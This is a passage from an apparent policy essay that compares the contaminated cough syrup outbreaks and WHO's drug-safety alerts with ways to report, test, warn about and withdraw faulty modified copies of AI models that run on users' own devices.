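Identifying the product took much longer. The first public warning came 43 days after the specialist's alert, and WHO issued its own 71 days after the specialist's. Officials had counted 30 deaths by 12 August and 66 by 29 September, though some of the deaths added after 12 August may have happened before then and been reported late.

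Missing product details were part of the problem. Investigators interviewed the caregivers of 26 of the children, and only 14 could name the maker of even one medicine the child had taken. Many children had taken several medicines. According to *Protective factors against acute kidney injury in children*, parents can also mistake the poisoning for the illness they are treating and keep giving the syrup.

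Laboratory tests of 23 samples found the solvents in four Maiden products. In December 2022, researchers compared 63 of the sick children with 258 other children from the same neighbourhoods. About 59% of the sick children had taken one of the suspect syrups, against 6% of the others (Bittaye, Byakika-Tusiime and colleagues (2025), *Causes and risk factors for an acute kidney injury outbreak among children*).

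In February 2020, the *Times of India* reported that a children's syrup had harmed 17 children in Jammu, nine of whom died. *The Medicine Quality Monitoring Globe*, which presents an online map of news reports about bad medicines, notes that WHO issued its first global alert on such syrups more than two and a half years later. The newspaper report would not have identified Maiden's products, but it could have prompted other countries to test syrups for the same solvents.

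The response was faster when children died in India in 2025. WHO noticed clusters of illness on 30 September, and India's regulator told it on 8 October that at least three syrups were contaminated, according to RAPS's *WHO raises alert over DEG contaminated cough syrup*. WHO published its warning on 13 October (Reuters' *WHO warns of contaminated India cough syrups* (2025)). This 13-day interval is not directly comparable with the 106 days in The Gambia, because it starts when WHO noticed the illness, not when the syrups went on sale.

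Quicker alerts had not prevented another outbreak, and makers may have had little reason to fear causing one. In *Killer cough syrups, zero accountability*, Goyal and Raju (2026) investigated three Indian companies, including Maiden, linked to earlier deaths in India, The Gambia and Uzbekistan, and found that none had faced consequences in India.

International monitoring of bad medicines also lacks money. Governments coordinate this work through WHO's Member State Mechanism on Substandard and Falsified Medical Products. A WHO evaluation repeatedly raised concerns about the mechanism's finances but set no budget target, according to Hoffman and Anderson (2025) in *WHO Delays Falsified Medicine Mechanism Reform Amid Health Crisis*. In May 2025, governments postponed reforms to the mechanism for at least a year. The number of incidents reported to WHO had doubled between 2019 and 2023, and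 45 of the 47 countries in its African region had appointed contacts for the surveillance system, but WHO said it could not give countries the support they needed.

### What a report about a model would need

*Barriers to Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting Among Physicians, Nurses, and Pharmacists* points out that many drug safety signals begin with a clinician deciding that an event is worth reporting. Harm from a model is harder to recognise. A parent may follow a chatbot's advice on a dose without realising it is wrong, and someone who gets help with a crime has no reason to complain. A rejected loan applicant cannot tell from one decision that the model is biased. The most useful reporters may be professionals who see the results, such as staff at a poison centre, but they would have to ask patients about chatbot use.

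The report also has to identify the copy. Suppose a faulty copy has 200 reports, 20 of which describe dangerous medical advice, and the background share for other models is 1%. The reporting ratio is 10, as in the liver example. If reporters name only the model family, and the family's other copies have 4,800 reports, 48 of them about dangerous advice, the combined share is 68 in 5,000, or 1.36%. The ratio falls to about 1.4, below the usual threshold of 2, so analysts would miss the faulty copy.

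Few users could find a file's hash, but an app could add it to a report automatically, along with the template, system prompt and sampling settings. If the reporter has only a screenshot, a watermark (an identifying pattern built into a model) might help. However, Casper and colleagues note that quantization, fine-tuning or merging can make current watermarks undetectable. They also found no mention of watermarks or other provenance methods in the documentation of ten widely downloaded models, though some developers may use them without saying so.

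Unlike a medicines regulator, whoever receives the report can run the same file again. They could send the reported question 100 times each to the modified copy and the original model. If the copy gave the dangerous answer 30 times and the original twice, the modification would be the likely cause. That result would justify a warning, although it would not prove that the answer led to the reported injury.

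To do this, the centre would need its own archive of popular files, because an uploader can delete a faulty file. It would also need reports from many countries, since each country may have only one or two about a given copy. A shared centre would cost less than a separate one in every country, but the experience of WHO's mechanism suggests it would need a secure budget from the start.

### Incident databases and reporting duties

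The best-known public records of harm from AI are the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Both draw mainly on news reports, like the online map of bad medicines. A problem can appear in them before any official notices it, but they depend on journalists hearing about it. Entries generally describe the companies and systems named in the news. Journalists seldom know a file's hash or which template an app used, so an entry is unlikely to identify the exact derivative.

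Legal reporting duties fall mainly on large developers. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents. It has a separate reporting duty for providers of high-risk systems.

California's law on frontier AI, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Members of the public can report them too. A report must include the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model, but it need not identify which copy of the model was involved.

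A volunteer who compresses a small chat model would normally have no duty under these rules. The developer of the original model would seldom learn of harm from that copy, and so would usually have nothing to report. It would be more useful to place a duty on the businesses that supply modified copies to users, such as app makers and phone sellers. The duty could require them to record which model file each product contains and to pass on complaints with that information.

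### Ways to monitor models that send no usage data

Authorities could use four other methods, two to find faults and two to warn users.

| Method | Copies it covers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated testing | Popular files on hubs and in apps | Finds only the faults that testers look for |
| Reports from hosts | Copies that companies run online | Hosts may hide problems that could cost them customers |
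| Hub warnings and takedowns | Future downloads from that hub | Do not affect files people already have |
| Update notices in apps | Files on private devices | Need a cooperating app and an occasional connection |

Repeated testing is probably the best starting point, because it does not depend on users noticing harm. Unlike a one-off survey, which estimates how many popular copies are poor, monitoring has to find faulty files soon after they appear, so testers would concentrate on new files. They would retest old ones only when an app changed its template or researchers discovered a new jailbreak.

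The timing of tests matters when a file spreads quickly. Suppose people download a faulty copy 100,000 times a month at a steady rate. A laboratory that tests new files once a month would start testing it after about 50,000 downloads on average. If the laboratory instead tested each file when it reached 1,000 downloads, and the test took a day, it would find the fault after about 4,300 downloads.

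Casper and colleagues call testing thousands of models an unsolved problem, because the models differ in design and new ones arrive constantly. A screen that takes few resources, such as Kadadekar's index of changes in refusal style, could reduce the work. Medicine testers use the same approach. For example, *Rapid screening of ethylene glycol and diethylene glycol* presents low-cost field tests for the solvents found in the syrups.

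Companies that host models online could supply evidence from real conversations. A host knows which file it runs and can count how often its filters catch a harmful answer. If the count jumps after a switch to a new 4-bit copy, the host could warn people who have the same file on their phones. It could report totals without sharing conversations. But a host's customers may ask different questions than phone users do, and its template and filters may differ, so a low count would not show that the local copy was safe.

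### Takedowns, warnings and update notices

When a hub learns that a file is faulty, it can delete the page or leave it up with a warning. Deleting the page stops new downloads from it, but people who already have the file may then find no explanation of the fault. For an accidental fault, it would be better to block the download and keep a page that gives the file's hash, describes the fault and links to a corrected version.

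The hub would also have to look for copies of the faulty file. It could use hashes to find exact re-uploads, but not modified versions. Casper and colleagues estimate that, with current methods, mapping the ancestry of all models on a platform such as Hugging Face would take millions of pairwise comparisons. They also note that hubs can struggle to find and remove models that break the hubs' rules.

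An app can warn people who already have a faulty file. It could download a signed list of faulty files and check the models on the phone against it, without revealing which models those are. The list could identify each file by its hash. A common type of hash is 32 bytes long, so a list of 10,000 files would take up about 320 kilobytes, plus a short explanation of each fault. Someone with no internet connection could get the list from a repair shop or on a memory card along with a new model.

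This system would work best for accidental faults, because a dishonest uploader could get around the list by changing a single byte of the file. Some users would also have old apps that never check the list.

App makers would have to decide whether to block a listed model or only warn about it. Blocking is safer if a model gives dangerous medical advice, but it could leave a rural health worker with no assistant. Whoever controls the list could also misuse it, for example to block a model that answers questions about a banned political party. A warning that gives the reason for the listing and lets the owner decide would limit that power.

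### Privacy and built-in reporting

Many people run a model locally to keep their questions private. An app that automatically sent conversations to a monitoring centre would remove that privacy. The risk is greatest where a question about abortion, sexuality or politics could lead to arrest. Removing names would not always help, because a medical question can identify someone in a small town.

Sending only totals, such as the number of refusals per week, would reveal less. But a fall in refusals could mean that the model had become less safe or that users were asking fewer dangerous questions. Even a total can expose someone if the centre also receives the phone's internet address.

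A report button is a better compromise. The app would fill in the file's hash and settings, show the user exactly what it was about to send, and include the conversation only if the user agreed. If the device was offline, the app could save the report and send it later. Most people would not use the button, and those who did might not be representative of all users.

A rough calculation suggests that the button could still be useful. If people reported 6% of harmful answers, the rate implied by the median in Hazell and Shakir's review, a copy that gave 500 such answers a year would generate about 30 reports. Only one or two would be usable if 5% identified the file, as with batch numbers in the Dutch study, but all 30 would be usable if the app always added the hash. The true reporting rate for models could be much lower, since users may not recognise a harmful answer. Even so, adding the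 hash automatically would make far more of the reports usable, and nobody would have to monitor private conversations.

### Withdrawal after people have the file

Suppose 100,000 people have a faulty copy when a hub withdraws it. If notices reach 60% of them and half of those replace the file, 70,000 people will still have it, and any of them can pass it on.

The Gambia's recall shows how much work it can take to reach people at home. The health ministry warned the public through radio, television, social media and places of worship, and aid groups helped it collect syrups from house to house. Officials could use the same channels to tell phone owners how to check an AI model, and repair shops could replace faulty files. But officials could not reasonably search phones from house to house, because that would be far more intrusive than collecting bottles.

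Models can cross borders through informal trade, which is also a problem for medicine recalls. In one syrup alert, republished in the Malta Medicines Authority's *Substandard (contaminated) Syrup Medicines*, WHO warned that the product might have reached neighbouring countries through informal markets.

News of a coming withdrawal may also lead people who want a model with weak safeguards to save a copy while they can.

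Withdrawal can be much more effective where one organisation manages many devices. A ministry that installed a model on 10,000 school tablets can replace it in the next update if it recorded which file it installed. On privately owned phones, faulty copies will probably disappear mainly as people switch to newer AI models. A notice could speed this up by offering a better model of the same size that owners can get without using much mobile data.
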